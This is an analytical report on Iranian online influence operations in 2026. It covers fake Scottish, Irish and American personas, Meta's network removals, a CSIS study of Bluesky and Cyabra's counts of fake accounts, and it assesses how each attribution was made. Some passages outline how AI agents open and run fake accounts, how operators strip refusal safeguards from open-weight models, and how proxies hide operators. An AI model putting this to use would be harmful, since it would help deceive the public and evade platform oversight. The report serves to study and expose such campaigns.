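2. They gave each persona a common Irish name and a photograph in which a phone hid the face. The photographs were probably stolen or AI-generated. The personas were variously students or graduates, recent converts to Islam, and fans of sport or the arts.
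3. They posted harmless material, such as motivational quotes and pictures of nature. They also shared a real politician's congratulations to pupils on their exam results, and a message in which the rap group Kneecap thanked fans for coming to a concert.
4. They took up a local grievance. About a quarter of the 5,405 posts mentioned Ireland, mostly in support of reunification. The personas shared 120 posts by a popular account called Irish Unity and 77 by Mary Lou McDonald, the president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin.
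5. They mixed in Iran's causes. Almost half of the posts were about Palestine, Israel or Iran. From 28 to 30 December 2025, the four accounts posted about nothing except Qasem Soleimani, the IRGC general whom the United States killed in 2020.
6. They changed identity and turned to the war. By March 2026, two of the accounts were suspended. The other two had new names and claimed to belong to Scottish independence activists in Edinburgh. They were posting footage of Iranian drone strikes and AI-generated mockery of Trump.

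The personas were not very convincing. More than 2,000 of the posts carried the hashtag of an unrelated Turkish television drama, presumably to reach its viewers. One persona called the winner of Ireland's presidential election an "MP", a title that the Irish parliament does not use.

The Latina personas followed a similar path, protesting against the American capture of Maduro in January 2026 and regularly attacking ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. After an ICE officer shot Renée Good in Minneapolis, one account described police brutality there as "just the tip of the iceberg of institutional racism".

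The Jerusalem Post reported that accounts across the network were posting Iranian propaganda about the war within 24 hours of the first strikes on 28 February. Accounts on Instagram and Bluesky followed in early March. They praised Ali Khamenei as a martyr, highlighted the deaths of Iranian children and shared an AI-generated picture of a destroyed American base. Ella Murray told the broadcaster Euronews that the accounts had "completely pivoted" and were posting the same footage with the same hashtags, which made them easier to identify (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*).

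These accounts had posted pro-Iranian content before the 2026 war. The Belfast personas promoted Khamenei in June and July 2025, around the time of the twelve-day war. In 2026, however, the accounts largely stopped posting about local politics, which was why most followers had read them.

Murray and Linvill think that Iran, facing a threat to its existence, used every account it had, including many that were poorly suited to influencing Americans or Israelis. This explanation is reasonable because a fake Scottish nationalist account takes months to establish and a week of tributes to Khamenei can expose it. An operator with time to spare would have introduced the war more gradually.

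### What AI contributed and what people did

AI produced some of the text, faces and war pictures. The best evidence about the text is OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), which describes how the operators used ChatGPT before the company banned them. OpenAI connects them to Storm-2035, the group that ran imitation American news sites in 2024. The operators typed requests in Persian and received batches of short posts, usually a dozen at a time, in English or Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela then published the posts on X.

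This let a Persian speaker pose as a Latina or a Scot, but it did not prevent publishing mistakes. One account that usually posted in English about Scotland once posted in Spanish about air strikes in Gaza, which suggests that an operator had used the wrong account.

Clemson's finding seems to contradict OpenAI's. The Jerusalem Post quotes Clemson's March report as saying that the content "shows no sign of being written by a large language model" and that some errors point to human action. In one case, an account posing as British copied another account's post but added a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, probably because the operator had been switching between Persian and English keyboards.

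OpenAI has better evidence about the posts it traced than an outside reader does, because it could read the requests, and a two-sentence post gives a reader very little to judge by. But OpenAI published its findings in June 2025, so they don't cover later posts, many of which people may have written themselves. The stray Persian character shows only that someone typed or edited that hashtag by hand, and a language model could still have written the rest of the post.

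People apparently ran the accounts. The Latina accounts posted nearly the same amount at nearly the same times, all through X's website. The British and Irish accounts fell into clusters with similar habits, which suggests that several operators each ran a group of personas. Software could have scheduled some of the posts, but the mistakes look like the work of a small staff, and there is no sign that an AI agent opened accounts and chose subjects on its own.

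The ChatGPT posts had almost no audience. OpenAI reports that a typical one had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. It rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale.

### The fake Scots of 2024

The earlier network did much better, and it started before ChatGPT was released. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified more than 80 accounts on X that had been posting since late 2021. About 90% claimed to belong to women, including one who described herself as a former nurse hoping for less inequality. Nearly all the profile photos appear to have been stolen from real people, and a handful were probably AI-generated.

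| | Network exposed in September 2024 | Network exposed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | More than 80 on X | 47 on X, 9 on Instagram, 5 on Bluesky |
| Claimed homes | Scotland, England, Northern Ireland | The same, plus Ireland, Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile |
| Posts on X | About 250,000 | 59,403 |
| Reposts by others | More than 1 million | Thousands |

The 2024 accounts together had nearly 250,000 followers. Most of their posts received little response, but the most popular had 82,000 likes and over a million views. Linvill and Warren therefore argue that the typical post is a poor measure of an influence operation. That is a good reason not to dismiss the 2026 network just because most of its posts failed, although nobody has reported a comparable success for it.

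Linvill and Warren also estimated how much of the Scottish independence debate on X came from the network. Between January and March 2024, just over 520,000 posts contained "Scotland" or "Scottish" together with "independent" or "independence". The network wrote or reposted at least 4% of them. The true share was probably higher, because many of its posts were pictures with hardly any text, which a keyword search would miss. The estimate doesn't measure how many people paid attention to the posts.

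The network's share was also four to five times that of the Scottish National Party's official account, but this compares more than 80 accounts with one and leaves out the party's politicians and its thousands of real supporters.

Posts about British politics and Scottish independence received likes roughly in proportion to their number. Posts about Gaza received far fewer, and in some weeks almost none, even when the accounts posted about it constantly. People who followed the fake Scottish accounts for their views on Scotland were apparently much less interested in their views on the Middle East. If the same was true in 2026, the operators gained little by using these personas to post about the war.

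Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that real Scottish and Irish people interacted with the 2026 accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that the accounts "potentially reached millions", but also that their reach was relatively limited, according to the study. Each of the Belfast personas had at most a few hundred followers. Meta said that a third of the listed Instagram accounts were inactive during the war and that the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers between them. It removed a larger Iranian network that same month. The operation probably belongs in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, because it appeared on several platforms without clearly breaking out on any.

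Bluesky told Kornick that it had taken down every account on Clemson's list. X suspended most of its share after the report came out.

### How strong the link to the IRGC is

The evidence that people in Iran ran the 2026 network is strong. X now displays each user's estimated location and regional app version. Five of the network's X accounts had connected through the "Iran Android App" and ten through the "West Asia Android App", although their profiles listed homes in the Americas or the British Isles. Instagram's data placed eight of the network's nine Instagram accounts in Iran.

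Such data can be wrong because a virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. The Belfast personas used one set to the Netherlands, and ISD warns that a VPN can also distort the app information. But a VPN is much more likely to hide an Iranian operator than to make a real Scot look Iranian. The "West Asia" label is weaker evidence because it covers many countries.

Iran's internet shutdowns provide separate evidence linking such accounts to Iran. UK Defence Journal, a British defence news site, was following its own sample of fake supporters of Scottish independence when Iran's connections collapsed in June 2025. They all stopped posting at the same moment, and none came back until the shutdown ended. The site saw the accounts fall silent again in January 2026 as Iran went offline.

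The war complicates this, because accounts in the Clemson network kept posting even though Iran had cut the internet then too. As with the accounts Golden Owl examined, their operators may have had protected access or worked from abroad. The accounts that posted about the war may also not be the ones that fell silent earlier.

None of this shows which part of the Iranian state was responsible. The case that it was the IRGC seems to depend mainly on the 2024 investigation, in which Linvill and Warren followed a single false story.

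On 16 November 2023, a website called notourwar.com published an apparently invented article claiming that American personnel at Souda Bay, a naval base on Crete, had exposed secret American help for Israel's attacks on Gaza. The website shared an internet address with three fake news sites that Microsoft had attributed to Iran.

Three days later, the fake British accounts began to promote the story. Eventually 35 of them mentioned it in at least 238 posts, with hashtags that nobody outside the network used. On 20 November, IUVM Press, the site that had once copied Khamenei's message to pilgrims, published the article word for word. The US Justice Department had seized ten of IUVM's web addresses in 2020, saying the IRGC or someone acting for it used them.

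A second clue was the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood", which the accounts used against Israeli athletes in the summer of 2024. It had appeared shortly before on a website affiliated with IUVM Press and almost nowhere else.

The Souda Bay story is better evidence of a connection to IUVM than the Olympic slogan. An ordinary sympathiser could have copied the slogan from IUVM's site, but the accounts were promoting the Souda Bay story a day before IUVM published it, when hardly anyone else knew about it. OpenAI's later report *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes another possible connection through five banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced material for websites and social media accounts linked to IUVM and Storm-2035.

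Linvill and Warren concluded that the IRGC or someone acting on its behalf ran the 2024 network, so the operator may have been a contractor. Applying that conclusion to the 2026 accounts assumes that the same people were behind both networks, which the similar personas and causes make likely. However, OpenAI calls Storm-2035 only "likely" linked to Iran and does not mention the IRGC. Taken together, the evidence makes it close to certain that the operators were Iranian and probable that the IRGC was involved.

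### The CSIS study of Bluesky

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked for similar accounts on Bluesky but had much less evidence about who ran them. Their study, *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, centres on 19 "core" accounts. They chose Bluesky because outsiders can download its data for free, and looked through its Discover feed for accounts that resembled the Iranian ones in earlier research.

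The warning signs included bot-like posting, many posts or reposts in a short time, little genuine engagement, quick changes of subject and links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged. The researchers also looked for support for the Palestinians and hostility to Israel and the Trump administration, which are the usual themes of Iranian operations.

The researchers then collected 9,012 posts from the accounts' feeds between 28 February and 31 March 2026. Software grouped the posts by topic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, helped identify the narratives. The researchers combined these into three themes.

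| Theme | Average reposts | Average likes | Reposts compared with other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran as both victim and victor | 45 | 138 | About 35% fewer |
| A war that Israel chose | 54 | 142 | About 20% more |
| Divisions in Western countries | 150 | 470 | About 41% more |

The percentages come from a statistical model, so they differ from what the simple averages would suggest.

Posts about Western divisions made up 23% of the total and reached an estimated 293,666 users. They said that Trump had started the war to distract people from the Epstein files, or that the war was raising fuel prices and taking money from healthcare. Some spread a false rumour that Trump's son Barron had bought oil futures just before the first strikes. Posts with a more negative tone were shared more, but openly abusive ones were shared less.

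The researchers also mapped who reposted the core accounts. They linked each user to every core account the user had reposted, then looked for groups of users with many links in common. They found 15 such communities, most of which depended heavily on a single core account. The most popular account had 5,489 reposts from 3,048 users. Another had 2,268 reposts from only 587 users, who on average reposted it about twice as often as the first account's users did.

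The map shows that the accounts had mostly separate audiences. CSIS overstates this result when it concludes that they were "deeply embedded" in these communities. A map made only of links to 19 accounts will tend to divide into those accounts' audiences, whether or not the accounts had worked their way into existing communities. A map of links to 19 people who post about gardening would probably look similar.

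### Iranian accounts or Americans who oppose the war

The method cannot reliably distinguish Iranian operators from Americans who oppose the war. CSIS "does not claim definitive attribution" of the accounts to Iran, but it calls them a "high-confidence sample of suspicious accounts" and describes their posts as part of Iran's disinformation campaign.

Most of the warning signs also fit a committed activist, who may post dozens of times a day, have few followers and switch from Gaza to the Epstein files to petrol prices within an hour. Links to flagged Iranian websites would be stronger evidence, but an account apparently did not need to show every sign to be included. The themes of the posts are even weaker evidence than the warning signs. CSIS cites polling in which 61% of Americans disapproved of the war, so tens of millions of people had their own reasons to complain about its cost.

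The results are also somewhat circular, because the researchers picked accounts partly for criticising Israel and Trump and then found that such criticism was prominent in the accounts' posts.

Another problem is that the engagement figures include posts the core accounts shared but didn't write. Only about 58% of the posts were their own. If a suspicious account shared a popular American's complaint about fuel prices, that post and all its likes went into the averages. The high figures for posts about Western divisions may therefore partly reflect the popularity of Americans' own criticism of the war.

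The researchers could have strengthened their analysis by applying it to a comparison group of war opponents whose identities were known and checking whether the results differed. They could also have tested their warning signs on the five Bluesky accounts that Clemson had identified. CSIS does not name its 19 accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any of those five.

Clemson's criteria in 2024 were much stricter. An account had to share several pictures or other media original to the campaign, and belong to a group of at least four accounts whose timing and software were too similar to be a coincidence. A sincere Scottish nationalist could agree with all of the network's opinions without meeting either criterion.

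A later CSIS commentary, *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, is less cautious about attribution. It says "Iranian accounts" spread the rumour about the Trump family's oil futures, and cites the Bluesky study for the claim that this type of narrative drew the most engagement.

CSIS recommends that platforms use AI agents to find such accounts and refer them to human moderators for possible removal. If the agents relied on the study's warning signs, many of the accounts they flagged could belong to Americans who oppose the war.

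## The Instagram networks Meta removed in March and August 2026

In 2026 Meta announced that it had removed two networks, mostly on Instagram, in which people in Iran posed as Americans. Meta can see the devices and internet addresses behind accounts on its platforms, evidence that CSIS did not have for Bluesky. The first network had 294 Instagram accounts and drew almost no response, while the second had 31 and attracted about 79,400 followers. In September the *New York Times* reported that Iran had used AI agents to run accounts much like those in the second network.

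Meta announced these removals in March and August 2026, but it had removed the first network in the last quarter of 2025, before the war. Its August report mainly covers the first half of 2026.

### The network announced in March

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) came out on 11 March, the same day as Clemson's findings. It describes a network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages. About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, while the pages had about 15 followers. The operators bought no advertising. They mainly addressed Americans, although a smaller, earlier part of the network addressed Arabic speakers in Iraq.

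Meta analyses influence operations as a "kill chain", the sequence of steps that operators have to complete. Investigators can then look for the earliest step at which they could stop an operation.

1. The operators started on X in 2024, with dozens of invented American residents who shared one another's posts. They expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026).
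2. They built two kinds of persona. "Creators" had jobs, interests and life stories, and produced original posts. Among them were a women's rights activist, a cartoonist from Albania and a political scientist, supposedly American, with a doctorate. "Amplifiers" were simpler accounts that liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts. The operators also invented a media brand called Insighted 360.
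3. The creators tried to reach real people's audiences. They reshared posts by well-known supporters of the Palestinians, added their own captions and tagged the original authors, probably hoping that the authors would share the posts in return. The amplifiers then made these posts look popular.
4. After Meta removed the network, the operators quickly came back with cruder accounts that did little except comment. Some joined conversations about protests and crackdowns inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, presumably for later use. Meta removed these too.

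The clearest use of AI was in the profile pictures. Each creator had several AI-generated pictures that appeared to show the same person, whereas the Belfast personas had hidden their faces behind phones. An account looks more genuine when the same face appears in different pictures. Generated pictures also have no original for a journalist to find, as one might with a stolen picture.

Meta reports that this work drew "negligible engagement from authentic communities". The 41,000 followers average only about 140 per Instagram account, and Meta does not say how many of them were real people.

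Meta says it caught the operation "in its infancy". This is fair for Instagram, where the accounts aimed at Americans were only months old, but the operators had been active on X since 2024.

At a briefing on the report, Meta said it had not yet seen significant new influence campaigns tied to the war. According to The Record, David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, said influence operations "don't usually appear overnight" because operators need time to change their message and build accounts. This is compatible with Clemson's finding that some accounts turned to the war within 24 hours, since those accounts already existed and Agranovich was talking about new campaigns. His statement also covers only the first 12 days of the war.

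### The network announced in August

The second network had 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran accounts that posted memes about American politics. The posts, some of them made with AI, attacked Republicans and dealt with immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Meta does not list the war with Iran among the subjects.

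| | Announced in March | Announced in August |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram accounts | 294 | 31 |
| Facebook accounts and pages | 10 | 4 |
| Instagram followers | About 41,000 | About 79,400 |
| Followers per Instagram account | About 140 | About 2,560 |
| Engagement, according to Meta | "Negligible" | "Meaningful but limited" |

The second network had about 18 times as many followers per account, though this figure is rough because Meta counts someone who follows several of the accounts only once. The memes are the most likely reason, since people follow a meme account for its jokes and may never wonder who runs it, while a fake political scientist has to seem like a real expert before anyone listens to her.

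The operators also tried to reach better-known people's audiences by tagging journalists and politicians in their posts and sending direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets, proposing to produce content together. None agreed, a Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. Nothing Meta has published puts the operation above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. It would have reached Category Five if a well-known politician had shared one of the memes.

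Meta told Axios that the network had "moderate" reach, but the article gives no view count. Axios considers the network's follower count notable for a state-backed campaign, though it was far smaller than the roughly one million followers that Iranian operators posing as Americans had gained on Facebook by October 2018 without generative AI.

Iranian operators also targeted audiences outside the United States. Meta removed another network that posed as local news outlets in Azerbaijan and had about 77,200 Instagram followers, almost as many as the American meme accounts. Its videos used AI-generated characters to criticise Azerbaijan's domestic policies. A third Iranian network, aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa, included accounts of supposed nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates.

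Meta linked both of the networks aimed at Americans to people in Iran but did not name any part of the Iranian government, which leaves open whether those people worked for a state agency, a contractor or someone else. Meta does name a government body when it is confident enough, as in the March report, which attributes a Pakistani network to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military.

### How American and Canadian proxies hid the operators

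Every internet connection has an IP address, which usually reveals the country and the company that provides the connection. Instagram would normally receive an Iranian address from someone who opened it in Tehran. If that person connects through a proxy, a computer that passes on other people's traffic, Instagram receives the proxy's address instead. A rented server in a data centre can be used the same way.

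Meta found that the operators of the August network used only American and Canadian proxies or hosting services. This consistency mattered because a single login from an Iranian address can expose an account. The operators of the network Clemson identified had been less careful, and Instagram's own data revealed most of their accounts. An outsider checking the same kind of data for the August network would probably have seen nothing unusual.

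But a proxy hides only where a connection comes from. Meta can still look for accounts that share a device, log in one after another or keep promoting the same posts. To avoid being linked, careful operators use "clean" devices, which have no history connecting them to other accounts. A data-centre address can also look odd, since most people use Instagram through a home or mobile connection, but it is weak evidence because many ordinary people use VPNs.

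Meta says it found the August network through an internal investigation. It shares some technical indicators with outside researchers but does not explain in its report which clues led it to Iran, so readers have to take the attribution largely on trust. Publishing those clues would help future operators avoid the same mistakes.

### The *New York Times* report on AI agents

In mid-September the *New York Times*, citing American officials and security researchers, reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run fake accounts. The groups built hundreds of agents from Chinese models that anyone can download, then let them open accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). American officials said this was one of the first times that agents built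 on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). They posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Officials and researchers described the campaign as state-backed. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that researchers said these campaigns were still fairly primitive.

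Downloadable models had already appeared in influence operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connected the company's public AI platform to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The models that officials described in September also operated the accounts.

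### How an agent-run network works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a programmer connects the model to software that can carry out its instructions, for example by controlling a web browser. The model receives a goal and a description of the screen. It outputs an action, such as clicking a button or typing a sentence, then receives the result and outputs the next action.

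Officials said the agents opened accounts, published posts and coordinated with each other, but public reports on the Iranian operation do not describe its software.

1. People choose the audience and the political message. They install the model and supply it with proxies, email addresses and phone numbers.
2. An agent fills in a platform's sign-up form, invents a name, a city and a biography, and adds a picture from an image generator. If the platform sends a code to confirm the account, the agent reads it from the email or phone service.
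3. The agent looks through the news, writes a post or has an image generator make a meme, and publishes it at an hour when the persona would be awake.
4. It comments on other people's posts and answers replies. A stored record of the persona's life and earlier statements keeps a student in Atlanta from turning into a designer in San Diego.
5. A coordinating program distributes subjects among the accounts and has some of them like or share what others post. It can also compare the results and order more of whatever did best.

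This differs from the operation that OpenAI linked to Storm-2035, in which ChatGPT wrote the posts and people apparently handled everything else. It also differs from older bots, which follow a fixed script. Traditional networks of fake accounts took a lot of labour, and their repetitive behaviour helped investigators find them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). An agent can word every comment differently and respond to what the other person wrote.

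Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the *New York Times* that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", according to The Jerusalem Post. A blog post by the company Two Six Technologies describes a similar aim in Russian and Chinese operations on X between 2024 and 2026. Their accounts increasingly behaved like people instead of flooding the platform with posts.

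People still have to decide which American quarrel to exploit and when to drop it, repair the software when a platform changes its sign-up form, and replace blocked accounts. Working accounts are hard to get. An Israeli company that tried the same method bought 10,000 accounts, and only about 1,000 worked. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep until they were old enough to look trustworthy. The company says that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation.

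### Whether Meta and the officials described the same network

The network Meta removed in August and the Iranian accounts in the *New York Times* report were very probably the same. Both used the same kind of persona, attacked the same party with memes and tried to attract journalists and politicians. Meta counted about 79,400 followers, and the newspaper reported nearly 80,000 during the first half of the year. Two separate Iranian operations might well share tactics, but they would be unlikely to have almost exactly the same number of followers. The match is an inference, because neither ChinaTechNews nor Al Bayan connects the Iranian accounts to Meta's removal.

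If the officials and Meta were describing the same network, the officials made two claims that Meta did not. They called the operation state-backed, while Meta reported only links to people in Iran. They also said that AI agents had created and run the accounts. Meta says that AI generated some of the content but does not mention agents in this case. Elsewhere in its August report, Meta says it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale".

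The Jerusalem Post connects the story to a passage in Meta's report about automated systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". Meta says there that several networks were experimenting with automation, but its example is a commercial operation in Israel, so the passage does not confirm what the officials said about Iran.

Meta and the officials could both be right. Thirty-five accounts are hardly "at scale", so Meta's general statement does not rule out agents in this network. Meta also sees only what happens on its own platforms, and an agent controlling a normal browser through a proxy may send Instagram much the same clicks and text as a person would. American officials may have had other evidence, such as intercepted messages or access to the operators' computers, but press accounts of their claims do not describe any. Axios reported that Meta had shared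 information about the operation with American law enforcement, so officials may have been able to combine Meta's findings with their own.

The reported scale is harder to explain. The "hundreds" of agents and "thousands" of accounts in press reports cover campaigns from all three countries, and one Israeli company alone bought thousands of accounts. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, as a small staff apparently did with the larger network Clemson identified. Iran may have had more accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta could not remove, but nobody seems to have published a count.

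It is reasonable to believe that agents took part in the Iranian operation, since the newspaper cited both officials and security researchers. There is much less reason to think that agents explain its following, because a few hard-working people might have attracted as many followers with similar memes. The following also does not show that the operation changed anyone's opinion. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion.

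### Why a privately run model is harder to police

The Chinese models, which news reports call "open-source", are more precisely "open-weight". Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. Every ChatGPT request, however, goes to computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can notice that someone writing in Persian keeps asking for posts written as if by Latinas in Texas, and close the account.

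Meta found a Russian network after receiving information from OpenAI, and removed 24 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. The network promoted the "International Burke Institute", an invented think tank that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI had disrupted the operators' use of its models to promote the institute's website. It checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Langmoen reports in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* that evidence from ChatGPT also exposed Iranian operators who invented journalists.

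If the operators run a model on their own computers, its developer never receives their requests, so it does not learn of the operation, cannot report it to Meta and has no account to close. Al Bayan reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told the *New York Times* that running models independently makes it harder for developers to intervene when someone misuses them.

The operators can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards may attract attention if the model is on a company's servers, but on a private computer the operators can keep trying until they succeed. Officials said the groups had in a number of cases disabled safeguards against creating fake accounts and manipulating online discussion, Al Bayan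 reports.

This removes one opportunity to detect an operation, but the accounts still have to appear on Instagram or X, where the platform can examine how they behave. If the operators rent servers for the model, the hosting company may also notice something. Meta identified generative AI in every influence network covered by its August report. It says it found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which are hard to hide completely even with AI.

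The Regulatory Review is more pessimistic and cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half the cases tested. That is a serious problem for readers and for tools that judge a text by its wording. It matters less to an investigator who can see that 31 supposed strangers use the same few proxies. But Meta's confidence also has a weak basis, because its figures leave out any accounts that agents run well enough to escape detection.

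## Cyabra's investigations of automated accounts, and who else spread the fakes

The most widely quoted figures on fake accounts in this war come from Cyabra, the Israeli company that traced hundreds of videos of grieving American families to two or three prompts. It published two studies in March 2026. News organisations cited the first as evidence that Iran had used tens of thousands of fake accounts to win 145 million views, but Cyabra itself attributed far fewer views to fake accounts. Unlike Meta, Cyabra had no access to the platforms' login records.

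### What the two studies counted

Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March. The company counted more than 37,000 pieces of content promoting Iran's version of the war, with over 145 million views and 9.4 million engagements. TikTok had 72% of the views, Facebook 18%, X 9.8% and Instagram 0.2%. Cyabra judged 19% of the accounts involved inauthentic.

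The posts mainly claimed that Iran was hitting targets across the region, had extraordinary weapons, and had tricked its enemies into bombing decoys. The decoy claim began on 1 March, when US Central Command released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes. Within hours, according to Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, inauthentic accounts were circulating videos claiming the aircraft were only paintings on the runway.

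The second study runs to 23 March and covers 47 accounts with more than 40 million views. Their AI-generated videos showed rows of flag-draped coffins, American soldiers in distress and children mourning their fathers. One account, which had posted harmless videos featuring children before the war, drew 17 million of the views. Another published seven videos within one minute on 15 March, and inauthentic accounts then filled the comments.

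The 145 million views in the first study cover all 37,000 pieces of content, whoever posted them. For the fake accounts alone, Cyabra reports 18 million "potential views", about an eighth as many. Potential views usually estimate how many people could have seen a post, for example by adding up followers, so the real audience may have been smaller still. Such estimates can become very large. An analysis reported by Fox News put the potential views of posts containing the word "Iran" at 1.5 trillion over the same eight days, or about 180 for every person on Earth.

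Later accounts often omitted this distinction. Benson and Novoselsky (2026), writing for an Israeli news agency, attributed the 145 million views to tens of thousands of mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts and gave the period as two weeks. Cyabra added to the confusion by stating in its own summary that a "coordinated influence campaign" had generated all the views.

The number of fake accounts is also unclear. If 20,000 fake accounts were 19% of the total, Cyabra must have examined about 105,000 accounts, nearly three for every piece of content. That is possible if it included people who only shared or commented, but its report doesn't give the total. A few popular videos may have mattered more than the number of accounts. Three videos from one TikTok account, "iranwar49", together had about 13 million views, or 9% of total views.

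### How a company decides that an account is fake

Cyabra does not publish its scoring method. Companies that do this work generally proceed as follows.

1. They collect posts containing chosen keywords or hashtags, and list the accounts that wrote, shared or commented on them.
2. They examine each profile. A recent creation date, a stolen photograph or a name ending in random digits raises suspicion, especially if many accounts appeared on the same day.
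3. They look at posting times. An account may post around the clock without a break for sleep, or stay silent for months and then post constantly.
4. They search for repeated material, such as the same caption or video on accounts that have no visible connection.
5. Software combines these signs into a score, and the company labels every account above a certain score inauthentic.

Cyabra's most detailed example is a TikTok account purportedly based in Los Angeles. It had been dormant for several months and became active immediately after the war began. Its 44 misleading posts had 3.3 million views, though it had only 5,664 followers. Some captions apparently included the prompts its owner had typed into a video generator, which is good evidence that the videos were artificial. Cyabra places the account in Iran but does not explain how it determined this.

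Most of the signs also have innocent explanations. Cyabra cites 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March and another 1,191 at 11:00 as proof of synchronised activity. The 37,000 posts over eight days average about 190 an hour, so these bursts were five or six times the average rate, but dramatic news could have the same effect. Seven videos posted in one minute are better evidence of scheduling software, though anyone can use such software.

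An account can be inauthentic without being automated, because a person can run a fake account by hand. Myers and colleagues reported that many of the pro-Iranian posts seemed to come from accounts controlled by people.

### How false positives inflate the count

A false positive is a genuine account that the software labels fake. Suppose a company examines 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are fake. Its software catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine accounts, so it flags 45 fake accounts and 95 genuine ones. The company reports that 14% of the accounts are fake when the true share is 5%, and about two-thirds of the accounts on its list belong to real people. False positives outnumber the fakes caught because the sample contains far more genuine accounts than fake ones.

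The same arithmetic works in reverse for Cyabra's 19%. Let *p* be the true share of fake accounts and *f* the share of genuine accounts that the software wrongly flags. If the software catches 90% of the fakes, then 0.19 = 0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). The error rates below are invented, because Cyabra does not disclose its own.

| Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | True share of fake accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are genuine |
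|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 0% |
| 5% | 16% | 22% |
| 10% | 11% | 47% |
| 15% | 5% | 75% |

If the software wrongly flagged 19% of genuine accounts, it could produce Cyabra's result from a sample with no fake accounts. Errors can also lower the count. If the software never flagged a genuine account but missed half the fakes, it would report 19% when the true share was 38%.

The percentage also depends on which accounts Cyabra examined. Carahsoft, a software reseller that offers *The AI Propaganda War* for download, says the analysis covered posts promoting pro-Iranian narratives, along with related keywords and hashtags. The 19% therefore seems to describe accounts taking part in pro-Iranian conversations, and cannot be applied to TikTok users or to everyone discussing the war. The recurring hashtags, which Cyabra treats as a sign of coordination, are also unsurprising if the company used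 hashtags to find the posts.

### What links the accounts to the Iranian state

Cyabra offers little evidence that the Iranian state ran these accounts. It notes that they presented Iran as the winner and used the hashtag #israelterroriststate, as did campaigns it detected after Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, but any supporter of Iran might do both.

On the second study, Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026) adds that earlier Iranian operations also built audiences with harmless posts before turning to propaganda. The fake Scottish accounts that Clemson linked to the IRGC did the same, but Clemson also had location data and other evidence. Someone who makes money from AI videos would also switch to the war once it became the most popular subject.

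Others nevertheless stated the attribution more firmly when they repeated it. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* refers to a report, apparently Cyabra's, that "traced" a campaign of identical videos and synchronised posts to the Iranian regime. The accounts were pro-Iranian and some of them probably worked together, but nobody has shown who directed them.

Cyabra sells detection services, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. It also seems to find fake accounts wherever it looks. On its website, Cyabra reports coordinated inauthentic activity in all six of the competitive 2026 midterm races it analysed, and in the backlash against Sony's decision to phase out PlayStation discs. Fake accounts may be that common, but readers need a published error rate to judge how often Cyabra mistakes real accounts for fake ones.

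Another Israeli group, the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism (ICT) at Reichman University, examined similar material, including AI-generated images of a female Israeli pilot whom Iran had supposedly captured. ICT's *Iranian TikTok campaign seeks to shape war perceptions using AI* calls Iran's use of AI a "strategic leap" beyond earlier efforts. The report supports Cyabra's account of what was on TikTok but does not test Cyabra's count of fake accounts.

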